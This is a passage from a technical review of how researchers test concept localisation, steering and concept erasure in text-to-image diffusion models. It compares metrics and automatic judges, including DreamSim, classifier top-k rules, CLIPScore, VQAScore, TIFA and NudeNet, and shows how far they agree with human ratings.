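They therefore measured the change in the image with DreamSim, a learned measure of how different two pictures look. They generated images from 32 prompts at several strengths and compared each one with the unsteered image from the same prompt and noise. For each method and attribute, they then chose the strength with the highest success rate among those whose average DreamSim distance stayed within a set limit.

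| Method | Success at budget 0.3 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM | 16.4% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| Concept Sliders | 16.8% | 56.6% | 75.8% |
| Activation oracle | 40.6% | 67.6% | 81.2% |

The oracle and Concept Sliders are only 5 points apart with the loosest budget, or about 14 of 256 images, but the oracle succeeds more than twice as often as Concept Sliders with the tightest. A comparison at a single arbitrary strength could have suggested either that the two perform similarly or that the oracle is much better.

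The gap at 0.3 may be partly an artefact of the strengths the team tested. They tried six for the oracle, from 0.5 to 4, but only four for Concept Sliders (1, 2, 4 and 8). If a slider's weakest setting already exceeded the budget, the method had to fall back on no steering. Concept Sliders scored 0% on pencil sketches either for this reason or because the settings within the budget had no effect. Testing a finer range of strengths would settle the question. The team also chose the strengths and reported the results on the same 32 prompts, which makes all the success rates somewhat optimistic and favours methods with more settings to choose from.

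An equal amount of change also doesn't guarantee the right kind of change. When steering towards a minimal composition with a plain background, the VLM method replaced the scene with a close-up of a glowing display. The judge accepted 41% of its images at the tightest budget, compared with 31% for the oracle. Because the budget limits only the average change across images, a method can stay within it by leaving half the images unchanged and ruining the rest.

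In their test on eight components, Yamamoto and colleagues used a fixed steering strength, and steering random components left the images almost unchanged. This shows that the selected components have more influence at that strength, but not what would happen if the random components changed the images by the same amount. A researcher could test this by steering more random components, or steering them more strongly, until their average DreamSim distance matched that of the selected components, and then comparing the success rates.

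### When the name stops working

Most tests use prompts that name the concept, such as "an image of a dog", so they can't distinguish a model that can no longer draw dogs from one that has only lost the link between the word and the picture.

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested this on 206 concepts: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. For each concept, ChatGPT wrote five short and five long descriptions that don't name it. One description of "dog" mentions a loyal companion with a wagging tail. Wei and colleagues generated 30 images per prompt and used a different classifier for each type of concept. They also tested other concepts of the same type, some chosen at random and some that ChatGPT picked as similar to the target.

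The table gives the share of images in which the classifier found the object, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three erasure methods. Wei and colleagues say all three methods change cross-attention weights to redirect the target concept to something unrelated.

| Model | Target, by name | Target, long description | Random other objects | Similar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.3% | 76.8% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
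| ESD | 10.3% | 38.3% | 87.8% | 74.6% |
| UCE | 17.4% | 26.2% | 93.4% | 86.0% |
| MACE | 1.4% | 29.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% |

MACE appears to erase an object almost perfectly when the prompt names it, but with a long description, its images contain the object 38% as often as the unmodified model's do. MACE erases best of the methods when prompts use the object's name, but UCE does when they use a description. At least for objects, a low rate of appearance in response to the name is therefore weak evidence both that the model has lost the concept and that the altered weights were responsible for producing it.

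Erasure results need to be compared with results from the unmodified model. Given a short description of a celebrity, unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a recognisable version of the right person only 4% of the time. All the erasure methods score high on celebrity descriptions, but this is weak evidence of erasure because the model could rarely do the task before it was modified.

A low rate after an intervention can exaggerate its effect if the unmodified model's rate was also low. Given short descriptions, the unmodified model produced the target art style in 18.6% of images, and MACE produced it in 11.6%, so about three-fifths of the ability remained. This fraction is a rough estimate because, at such low rates, the classifier's false positives could account for part of both figures.

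Testing with ordinary descriptions can't prove that a concept is gone, because a deliberate search may still find prompts that bring it back.

### Near and distant concepts

A specific intervention should not affect other concepts, and concepts similar to the target are most at risk. In the table above, MACE lowered the rate for random other objects by 3 points and the rate for similar objects by 15. Models edited to erase "bicycle", for example, had trouble drawing motorbikes. Testing only random objects would make the side effects seem minor.

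When ESD erased an art style, it also reduced the rate for other styles, from 67.5% to 31.3% for randomly chosen ones and from 68.7% to 20.0% for similar ones. This suggests that the method suppressed much of what paintings have in common, not only the style of one artist.

A concept can also be a neighbour because it has a similar shape or appears in similar settings. For example, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Text Prompts* that a model may lose the concept of a camera when someone erases guns. They argue that the usual check, comparing images with everyday captions from the COCO dataset, misses this kind of damage because most of those captions have little to do with the erased concept. They propose testing concepts that share the target's shape or context but differ in meaning. A good set of neighbours would contain both kinds, and the researcher should choose it before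 seeing any results.

### Image quality

General quality scores such as FID are useful for flagging problems, but they can't replace tests of other concepts. In the object tests by Wei and colleagues, FID improved from 42.9 to 34.8 under ESD (lower is better), even though the model lost about a fifth of the objects similar to the erased one. In the celebrity tests, FID improved from 130.0 to 84.2.

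This is probably because the reference photographs came from COCO. A model that replaces celebrity portraits with ordinary scenes will produce images that look more like COCO as a set, whether or not the individual images are better. The erasure itself can therefore improve the FID score.

A direct check for ruined images is easier to interpret. Yamamoto and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to compare each image from the swap experiment with two normal images and label it "ok", "degraded" or "broken". They counted a broken image as a failure even if it showed the right attribute. Degraded images, which had visible artefacts but a recognisable scene, could still count as successes, so it would help to report their share separately.

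### The number of components

Repeating the intervention with different numbers of components gives a curve, which is harder to misread than a single result. Nguyen and colleagues zeroed a growing share of weights and plotted accuracy on the target class and on the other classes. Accuracy on the other classes started to fall only after accuracy on the target class was close to zero. This pattern is better evidence of specificity than one point on the curve, because general damage should lower both accuracies from the start.

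Sometimes an intervention that removes a concept also lowers image quality. Basu and colleagues (2024) switched off 30, 50 and 100 of the 1,280 neurons in the layers that control style. Switching off more neurons removed more of the style but also reduced image quality further. They suggest that some of these neurons also carry other attributes.

Plotting the same curve for randomly chosen components helps identify the useful range. The ranked and random components may both have no effect at the left end and both destroy the image at the right end. The ranking is informative where the two curves are far apart.

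### Few components or many?

Researchers disagree about whether a model keeps its knowledge of a concept in a few places or spreads it widely. In 2023, Basu and colleagues concluded from causal tracing that knowledge is distributed over many layers of the U-Net. Nguyen and colleagues instead proposed the localization hypothesis, which holds that a small number of weights represent a concept and that removing them stops the model from generating it without affecting other concepts.

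*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* found that knowledge was concentrated in a narrow set of SANA's 10 blocks but more spread out in PixArt-α. The spread also varied between concepts within a single model. In FLUX, giving neutral text to 2 of the 57 blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters, while animals depended on more of the network. Van Gogh's style in PixArt-α also depended on more of the network.

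Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams measured.

Whether CAD's result is localized depends on the size of the components considered. CAD cuts few weights, but they are spread over the feed-forward layers, so the result is localized when measured in weights and distributed when measured in layers.

Causal tracing restores one layer at a time, which may favour the view that a concept is distributed across many layers. Many of the layers that Basu and colleagues found were self-attention layers and residual blocks, which process the image itself. Copying such a layer's activations from the clean run at every step can bring back much of the clean picture, including the concept, even if the layer has no special role in producing that concept. Prompt replacement tests only where the text enters, which may be a much smaller part of the process.

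**The threshold.** Suppose that a researcher gives neutral text to more and more of a model's 28 blocks, with these invented results.

| Blocks with neutral text | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept rate | 90% | 60% | 35% | 12% | 4% |

The concept depends on four blocks (14% of the model) if "removed" means that the rate has fallen by at least half, but on twelve (43%) if it means a rate below 5%. Counting the blocks for each artist in the study of diffusion transformers required a similar threshold. A style counted as removed when a style-comparison score passed 0.82, which roughly matched leaving the artist out of the prompt. That standard is reasonable, but a different one would have changed the counts. According to the study, its method can't determine the right number of blocks without such an external score.

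Even with a single method, the answer depends on the model. When Nguyen and colleagues used CAD to remove nudity, they counted the labels a nudity detector assigned to images generated from risky prompts.

| Model | Labels before | Labels after | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 798 | 43 | 5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 761 | 277 | 36% |
| SDXL | 748 | 95 | 13% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 514 | 157 | 31% |

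The share of weights cut was 0.075% in the first model and at most 0.03% in the last two, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, cutting a small share of weights had a large effect in all four models, and in two of them about a third of the detections remained.

The experiments therefore give good support to a limited form of the first half of the localization hypothesis, that removing very few weights can suppress many concepts. The second half, that other concepts are unaffected, is doubtful because CAD did some harm to the other object classes, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removed weights may serve several concepts. The experiments also don't show that the knowledge is in the removed weights, since a concept can depend on a few critical weights and thousands of others at the same time.

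### Where a concept is and where editing works

People often want to locate a concept so that they know where to edit the model. In language models, however, editing layers that causal tracing had not identified could also change stored facts, according to Nguyen and colleagues' account of *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). Tracing a fact to a layer may therefore be a separate problem from finding a good layer to edit.

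The same mismatch occurs in image generators. Causal tracing found most cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion unimportant, yet UCE erases concepts by editing those layers. Editing a layer can redirect information that passes through it, even if the model produced that information elsewhere.

In DeepFloyd, Basu and colleagues found layers where substituting a different prompt changed the concept, but their fast weight-editing method failed in those layers. They attribute the failure to the text encoder. Their edit changes the response to the subject's last token, but DeepFloyd's encoder spreads the relevant information over later tokens as well. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about the editing method than about whether they had found the right layers.

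Retraining only the located blocks can still be worthwhile. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* retrained 5 of the 28 blocks in PixArt-α to remove an artist's style. This worked about as well as retraining the whole model, disturbed other styles less, ran 15 to 20% faster and used about 30% less memory. Retraining any five blocks would save time and memory, and might also disturb other styles less, so showing that the location matters requires a comparison with retraining five other blocks. The study compared only with retraining the full model.

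A claim about where a model produces a concept should therefore rest on interventions in the unmodified model, and a claim about editing should rest on a comparison with edits to other parts of the model. The table lists the controls for both kinds of claim.

| Control | Mistaken conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Random components matched in number, layer and size | The selected components matter, when any similar cut would have the same effect |
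| Top components for another concept | The components are specific, when they affect almost everything |
| Same seeds | The intervention had an effect, when the starting noise differed |
| Separate prompts for selection and testing | The ranking is general, when it fits a few captions |
| Equal image change | One method is more precise, when it only changes the image more |
| Descriptions without the name, also run on the unmodified model | The model can't draw the concept, when only the name has stopped working |
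| Similar and distant concepts | Only the target changed, when its neighbours disappeared too |
| Image quality and a count of broken images | The concept is gone, when the pictures are ruined |
| Curve over the number of components | The concept depends on exactly *k* components, when *k* reflects the threshold |
| The same edit in other layers | The concept is located where the edit worked, when the edit works elsewhere too |

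## Automatic scores for whether a concept is present

A concept rate is calculated from yes-or-no decisions, but most judges first compute a number, such as the probability of a label or the similarity between a picture and a phrase. The researcher then has to choose the threshold at which that number counts as a yes. Two researchers using the same images and judge can report very different rates if they choose different thresholds.

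### Classifiers

An image classifier computes a raw score $z_i$ for every label on a fixed list and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

ResNet-50 usually assigns a probability to each of the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Under a top-1 rule, an image counts as showing a church only if "church" has the highest probability. Under a top-5 or top-10 rule, "church" only has to be among the five or ten most probable labels. The invented ranks below show how much the choice of rule affects the result.

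| Model | Rank of "church" in ten images | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 6 | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Altered | 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 6, 8, 9, 30 | 0% | 60% | 90% |

Erasure looks complete under the top-1 rule but almost absent under the top-10 rule. The top-1 rule counts a concept as erased from a picture as soon as one neighbouring label scores higher than the right one. The top-10 rule avoids this but can count a picture as showing the concept when it merely resembles it.

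*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* counts a church, parachute, garbage truck or tench (a fish) as present only if ResNet-50 ranks it first, but counts Van Gogh's style as present if a style classifier ranks him among its top ten artists. Its average erasure rate therefore combines a strict standard for objects with a lenient one for style.

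A classifier's score also depends on how many labels it can choose from. Lu and colleagues describe theirs as a ResNet-50 trained on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. If it has only those ten labels, a random ordering would put the right one in the top five half the time. They mainly report top-1 results, where a short list makes the task easier because the classifier has to distinguish a church from a fish or a petrol pump, but not from a monastery.

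A classifier's probabilities can also give a finer score. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) reports a detection score, which is the share of images that pass the top-1 or top-5 rule, and a confidence score. The confidence score is the average probability of the right label, with images that fail the rule counted as zero. It can show a decline that the detection score misses, such as when the label's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5 but the label still ranks first.

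All these rules make labels compete, which is a problem when a picture contains several things. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes a photograph whose only official label was "pier", although "dock", "speedboat", "sandbar" and "seashore" were also correct. A top-5 rule reduces the problem, but *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) points out that it doesn't fully capture images with many correct labels.

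A multi-label classifier gives each label its own probability, $1/(1+e^{-z_i})$, where $z_i$ is the label's raw score, so labels don't compete. Suppose "church" has a raw score of 3.0, "monastery" has 3.2, and all other scores are negligible. The ordinary classifier assigns them 45% and 55%, so "church" fails the top-1 rule. The multi-label classifier assigns them 95% and 96%, so both can count as present. The researcher must then choose a threshold for each label, ideally using images that people have already checked.

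### The cassette player

Unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated 500 images for the class "cassette player", and ResNet-50 ranked that class first in only 36 of them (7.2%). After Nguyen and colleagues removed the negative components, the count rose to 138 of 500 (27.6%). The low starting rate could mean that Stable Diffusion rarely generates a cassette player, or that ResNet-50 labels good pictures of one as something else, such as "tape player".

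Kertész (2021), in *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, proposes merging 42 ImageNet classes into neighbouring ones because people mixed up their photographs during labelling. For example, "cassette player" would be merged into "tape player". For one photograph of a cassette, a classifier's top five labels were tape player, cassette player, radio, cassette and loudspeaker.

ImageNet has other such pairs besides cassette players and tape players. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found pairs that none of the tested models could tell apart much better than chance. Some classes contain others. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that ImageNet's Indian and African elephants both also belong to its class "tusker".

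Two comparisons suggest that the label set is responsible for much of the low rate. The first is between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer 2.1. The rate for chain saws rose from 69.0% to 98.4%, so the earlier misses were probably due to the older model, but the rate for cassette players rose only to 15.6%. In the second, Bui and colleagues tested 25 ImageNet classes, including cassette players, under a more lenient top-5 rule. They report detection scores of about 60% for bell cotes (small rooftop structures that hold bells) and oboes, and about 100% for the rest. So "cassette player" is apparently almost always among the top five labels but rarely comes first.

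The generator may still be responsible for some of the errors. A top-5 rule can accept a radio as a cassette player, and older versions of Stable Diffusion had trouble with many classes. *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion* (2022) used a classifier that labels 88.55% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Across 861 classes, it correctly labelled an average of 4.16 out of 10 Stable Diffusion images per class. It recognised all ten greenhouses but only five of ten monasteries, and more specific concepts were generally harder. The rate also depends on the setup. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), which introduced the erasure method ESD, reports 15.6% for cassette players from unmodified Stable Diffusion with the same top-1 test.

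Counting the neighbouring label would help explain the rise after amplification. The invented figures below describe 100 images before amplification and two possible outcomes after it.

| Top label | Before | After: same devices, different label | After: more devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassette player | 7 | 28 | 28 |
| Tape player | 70 | 49 | 70 |
| Something else | 23 | 23 | 2 |

The measured rate rises from 7% to 28% in both outcomes, but only the second has more pictures of the device. Nguyen and colleagues report only the first row, so their figures fit either outcome.

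The relabelling explanation is more plausible because ResNet-50 already correctly labelled the team's five example photographs "cassette player" rather than "tape player". Removing weights to fit these photographs can shift the generated images enough for ResNet-50 to label them "cassette player" too, which counts as a success. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the same procedure raised the rate only from 15.6% to 18.6%, a difference of 15 images out of 500 that could be chance.

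Selecting prompts with the judge can create a similar bias. The CeFlune team kept a prompt only if its detectors found the concept in all five images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from it. On the selected prompts, ResNet-50 missed the church in 1.5% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's test images, but in 33.5% of those from the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Selecting prompts that suited the older model and the classifier would produce such a gap even if both models drew churches equally well, though the newer model may be worse at these prompts. Some prompts also passed by luck. ResNet-50 missed the tench in 32% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's test images, although it had found one in every image used for the selection.

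A researcher can avoid both problems by using one model to select the examples and prompts and a different one to score the results. The second model should also have a different label set, or it may make the same mistakes as the first.

### Detectors

An object detector outlines each object it finds and gives it a label and a confidence score, which makes detectors suitable for counting objects or checking their positions. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how GenEval, a popular test for image generators, uses one. A segmentation model finds the objects, and CLIP names the colour of each object after the background has been masked out. GenEval then compares the positions of the boxes around two objects to determine which is on the left or on top.

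The researcher chooses the minimum confidence and, for positions, how much the boxes may overlap. A limit on overlap can reject correct pictures, because a suitcase under a table lies inside the table's box. The detector can recognise only the categories it was trained on. GenEval uses a detector trained on COCO, whose categories include dining tables but not churches. Most dining tables in COCO appear from above with chairs or people around them, and the detector labelled a newer generator's table as a bench, with a confidence of 0.86.

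Most of the erasure studies measure nudity with NudeNet, a detector for exposed body parts. The CeFlune team counts an image as nude if any part has a score above 0.45, while Li and colleagues require 0.6, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Both include feet, bellies and armpits, so a picture of someone in a swimsuit can count as nudity.

Counting these categories can change which method looks best. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, NudeNet assigned 798 labels to the unmodified model's images, and 394 of them were for armpits, bellies and feet. CAD reduced the total to 43 and ConceptPrune reduced it to 62. Without those three categories, the totals are 28 for CAD and 23 for ConceptPrune, which reverses their ranking. One image can also add several labels to these totals, so a proper concept rate would be the share of images with at least one relevant label.

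### Similarity to a caption or a style

CLIP, which earlier experiments used to compare images with captions, converts a picture and a text into vectors of the same length. The cosine of the angle between the vectors measures how well the two match. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a score for an image vector $\mathbf v$ and a caption vector $\mathbf c$:

$$\text{CLIPScore}=2.5\times\max(\cos(\mathbf c,\mathbf v),\,0)$$

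Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, so they multiplied them by 2.5 to stretch the range to about 0 to 1. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that the mathematical maximum is 2.5. Other papers multiply the cosine by 100. The CeFlune team's reported average of 25.75 for the unmodified model would be 0.64 on Hessel and colleagues' scale.

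A CLIPScore usually lies between 0 and 1, but it isn't the probability that the concept is present. Suppose one image has these cosines with three captions.

| Caption | Cosine | CLIPScore | Share among three captions | Share without the castle caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a church | 0.27 | 0.675 | 73% | Over 99.9% |
| A photo of a castle | 0.26 | 0.650 | 27% | Not offered |
| A photo of a dog | 0.15 | 0.375 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

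An image with a score of 0.675 could show a castle instead of a church, since the two captions score almost the same, so the score doesn't mean a 67.5% chance of a church. To find out how many images with this score contain a church, someone has to look at a sample, and the answer depends on how many castles the sample contains.

The last two columns use CLIP as a classifier, as Li and colleagues do to detect objects. The usual method multiplies the cosines by about 100 and then applies the same formula as an ordinary classifier. The results look like probabilities, but they depend on which other captions are in the list. Removing the castle caption raises the church's share from 73% to almost 100% for the same picture. A useful list of captions includes the concepts that the altered model might draw instead.

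CLIP works best when one noun distinguishes the captions. Hessel and colleagues tested it on pairs of captions in which one had a wrong noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", and it gave the correct caption the higher score in 87.2% of pairs (chance is 50%). It is much less sensitive to how the words in a caption relate to each other. Lin, Pathak and colleagues note in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024) that CLIP tends to confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP is therefore a poor choice for testing a component that determines who does what, or which object is red.

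For style, *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* considers CLIP less reliable than Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD), an image encoder trained to give pictures in the same style similar vectors, even if their subjects differ. The score is the cosine between the vectors of two pictures, $\cos(\mathbf s_1,\mathbf s_2)$, so it requires reference pictures as well as a threshold. A good way to set the threshold is to score images made from prompts without the artist's name. If these images often reach 0.8 against Van Gogh references, a score of 0.8 is weak evidence that the style is present.

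### Questions about the image

A vision-language model can answer questions about anything it can recognise, so the researcher isn't limited to a list of labels. VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues introduced, is the probability that the model's answer is "Yes":

$$\text{VQAScore}=P(\text{"Yes"}\mid\text{image},\ \text{"Does this figure show \{text\}? Please answer yes or no."})$$

TIFA divides the prompt into several questions. A language model writes the questions and the expected answers $a_i$, a VLM gives its answers $\hat a_i$, and the score is the share that match:

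$$\text{TIFA}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[\hat a_i=a_i]$$

The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) also uses a set of questions, but it records which ones depend on others. A question about a dog's fur counts only if the picture contains a dog. Soft-TIFA, from Kamath and colleagues, asks one question for each object, attribute, number or relation in the prompt and replaces the right-or-wrong marks with the probability $p_i$ of the expected answer. It combines the probabilities in one of two ways:

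$$\text{arithmetic}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N p_i\qquad\qquad \text{geometric}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^N p_i\Big)^{1/N}$$

For the prompt "a wet dog in front of a church", image A shows a dry dog in front of a church, and image B shows a church on a rainy street with no dog. The probabilities of "yes" below are invented.

| Question | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Is the dog wet? | 0.20 | 0.60 |
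| Is there a church? | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Is the dog in front of the church? | 0.90 | 0.10 |

If any probability above 0.5 counts as a yes, the scores are as follows. The VQAScores and the cosines (0.29 and 0.26) used to compute the CLIPScores are also invented.

| Score for the whole prompt | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| VQAScore | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| TIFA | 0.75 | 0.50 |
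| DSG | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric | 0.64 | 0.23 |

TIFA gives image B credit for a wet dog because the rain led the VLM to answer "yes", but DSG does not because there is no dog. The geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean for both images because one very low probability makes the whole product small. Kamath and colleagues recommend the geometric mean for deciding whether an image matches its entire prompt, and the arithmetic mean for measuring how many of the parts are right.

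None of these totals is a good measure for studying which components produce churches. Every score in the second table is lower for image B, although its church is just as clear as the one in image A. An intervention that removes only dogs would therefore lower the average score of the "church" prompts. The researcher needs the separate score for "Is there a church?", which is 0.95 for one image and 0.97 for the other.

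Even a single question needs a threshold. An obvious choice is 0.5, but *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators* (Chen, Ross and colleagues, 2026) mentions that models answering generated questions can be biased towards "yes". If so, a higher threshold may be better. Averaging the probabilities avoids choosing a threshold but measures something different. If 100 images each score 0.6, their average is 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 gives a concept rate of 100%.

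VQAScore also requires a model whose probabilities are accessible. But it needs only one pass per image with a fixed question, as Chen and colleagues point out, while TIFA needs a person or program to write the questions, filter them and match the answers.

### Plain answers and grades

The simplest way to use a VLM is to ask it a question and record the answer. CeFlune used Qwen2.5-VL this way to check whether an image contained an apple, cup, sofa, bicycle or dog. This works with models that don't output probabilities, but the threshold for a yes is hidden inside the model, so the researcher can't adjust it afterwards.

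The wording of the question, like a threshold, helps determine what counts as present. A model should answer yes to "Is there a church in this image?" when only a distant steeple is visible, but it may answer no to "Is this an image of a church?" A forced choice such as "Is the door red or blue?" has no correct answer for a picture without a door, so it needs a third option. The answers can also change when a company updates its model, or become unavailable when it withdraws the model, which is why Kamath and colleagues recommend open models.

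A rubric allows more than two grades, which is useful when a concept can be partly present. According to Kamath and colleagues, a language model writes scoring rubrics along with the questions for each prompt in two recent benchmarks, OneIG-Bench and R2I-Bench. A rubric for churches could have four grades. The counts are again invented.

| Grade | Unmodified model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no church | 5 | 20 |
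| 1: some features, such as a steeple or arched windows | 10 | 45 |
| 2: recognisable but distorted or incomplete | 15 | 25 |
| 3: clear church | 70 | 10 |

If only images with grade 3 count as churches, the concept rate falls from 70% to 10%. It falls from 85% to 35% if grade 2 also counts, and from 95% to 80% if grades 1, 2 and 3 all count. Publishing the whole table lets readers apply their own standard. An average grade would hide these differences and give the step from 0 to 1 the same weight as the step from 2 to 3.

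### Scores for change and quality

Studies of erasure often report LPIPS, DreamSim and FID next to the concept rate. None of them measures whether a concept is present.

LPIPS compares two images through the activations of an image-recognition network. For each layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, it takes the difference between the two normalised activation vectors $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$, weights it by $w_l$, and averages the squared length over the layer's $H_l\times W_l$ positions:

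$$\text{LPIPS}=\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y'^{\,l}_{hw})\big\rVert_2^2$$

The weights come from people's judgements of which images look alike. DreamSim also learns from such judgements, but it represents each image by a single vector $\mathbf e$ and computes $1-\cos(\mathbf e_1,\mathbf e_2)$, so it emphasizes layout and content more than local texture.

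In the style test by Nguyen and colleagues, ESD changed Van Gogh images by 0.412, about twice as much as CAD's 0.198, but it also changed images in other artists' styles by 0.303. Its higher Van Gogh score could mean that it removed more of the style or that it changed more of the picture in general.

FID compares two sets of images instead of two pictures. It computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of a network's features for each set:

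$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, FID is the squared difference between the feature's means in the generated images and the reference photographs, plus the squared difference between its standard deviations. If churches are rare in both sets, removing every church will barely affect FID.

### Choosing a judge

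| Kind of concept | Judge to try first | Choices to fix and report |
|---|---|---|
| Object with an ImageNet class | Classifier | Top-1 or top-5; which neighbouring labels count |
| Object outside the classifier's list | VQAScore or a yes/no question about that object | Wording; minimum probability |
| Named character, celebrity or place | Yes/no question to a VLM that recognises the name | Wording; whether a lookalike counts |
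| Number or position of common objects | Object detector | Minimum confidence; allowed overlap |
| Attribute, such as "wet" | Question about the attribute, after checking for the object | Treatment of images without the object |
| Artist's style | CSD or a style classifier | Reference images and minimum similarity, or the number of top labels |
| Nudity | NudeNet | Minimum confidence; body parts; images instead of labels |
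| Anything that can be partly present | VLM with a rubric | Lowest grade that counts as present |

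## How well automatic judges agree with people

Most studies that compare automatic judges with people use ordinary images from unmodified generators. They report agreement as accuracy, kappa or a rank correlation, and the same judge can score well on one and poorly on another.

### Three measures of agreement

*UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces 600 prompts for testing generators and compares its judges with people on 1,200 cases from ten generators. Each case pairs an image with one requirement from its prompt, such as an object's colour or position. Five people decided whether the image met the requirement, and their majority vote counted as the right answer. The majority accepted 992 cases and rejected 208.

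| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Rank correlation over ten generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 87% | 0.56 | 91% | 33% | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.53 | 90% | 35% | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 76% | 0.21 | 84% | 62% | 0.90 |
| Always "yes" | 83% | 0 | 100% | 100% | None |

The detection and false-alarm rates are calculated from the error counts and generator scores that Wang and colleagues report. The last row shows a hypothetical judge for comparison.

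Accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge and the people agree. It can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Here, a judge that always said "yes" would be more accurate than Qwen2.5-VL. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

The observed agreement $p_o$ is the accuracy, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side accepts a case. People accepted 82.7% of the cases and Gemini accepted 80.8%, so $p_e=0.827\times0.808+0.173\times0.192\approx0.70$. Gemini's kappa is therefore $0.16/0.30\approx0.53$, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

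Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of $n$ items. If $d_i$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Gemini gave seven of the ten generators the same rank as people did. It put one generator two places too low and two generators one place too high, so the squared differences add up to 6 and $\rho=1-36/990\approx0.96$.

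### Why a poor judge can rank well

Qwen2.5-VL accepted 62% of the cases that people rejected, yet it still ranked the generators well. Each generator's score is an average over 120 cases, so a judge that makes errors at the same rate for every generator will usually keep them in order. With Qwen2.5-VL's overall error rates, a generator that meets 94% of the requirements would score about 83%, and one that meets 61% would score about 75%. The better generator would still rank higher, but the gap would shrink from 33 points to about 7.

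Testing a concept requires accurate rates, so a good rank correlation isn't enough. A judge that is too strict or too lenient can still have a high rank correlation, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. In the human study for GenEval 2, people found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image matched the whole prompt in 31.0% of cases, while Soft-TIFA's geometric mean gave it 44.6%. Soft-TIFA still ranked the eight generators in nearly the same order as people did.

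Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly accepted 35% of the cases that people rejected and wrongly rejected 10% of the cases that people accepted. Wang and colleagues call it moderately conservative because it made more wrong rejections (95) than wrong acceptances (73), but it had far fewer chances to accept a case wrongly, since people accepted almost five times as many cases as they rejected. The rate of wrong acceptances matters most when testing whether an intervention removed a concept, because most of the images may lack the concept. That rate should be lower for a plainly missing church than for the near misses in this set, but a researcher has to measure it.

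### Better scores or better models?

*DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings of individual images. In the largest set, GenAI-Bench, people had rated 9,600 images from 1 to 5 for how well they matched their prompts. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the human ratings on this set and two smaller ones. DEPICT is also the name of the team's own score.

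| Score | Model behind it | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | 0.168 | 0.300 | 0.057 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 (its original model) | 0.553 | 0.695 | 0.483 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.628 | 0.658 | 0.607 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.630 | 0.691 | 0.607 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 |
| DEPICT | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 |

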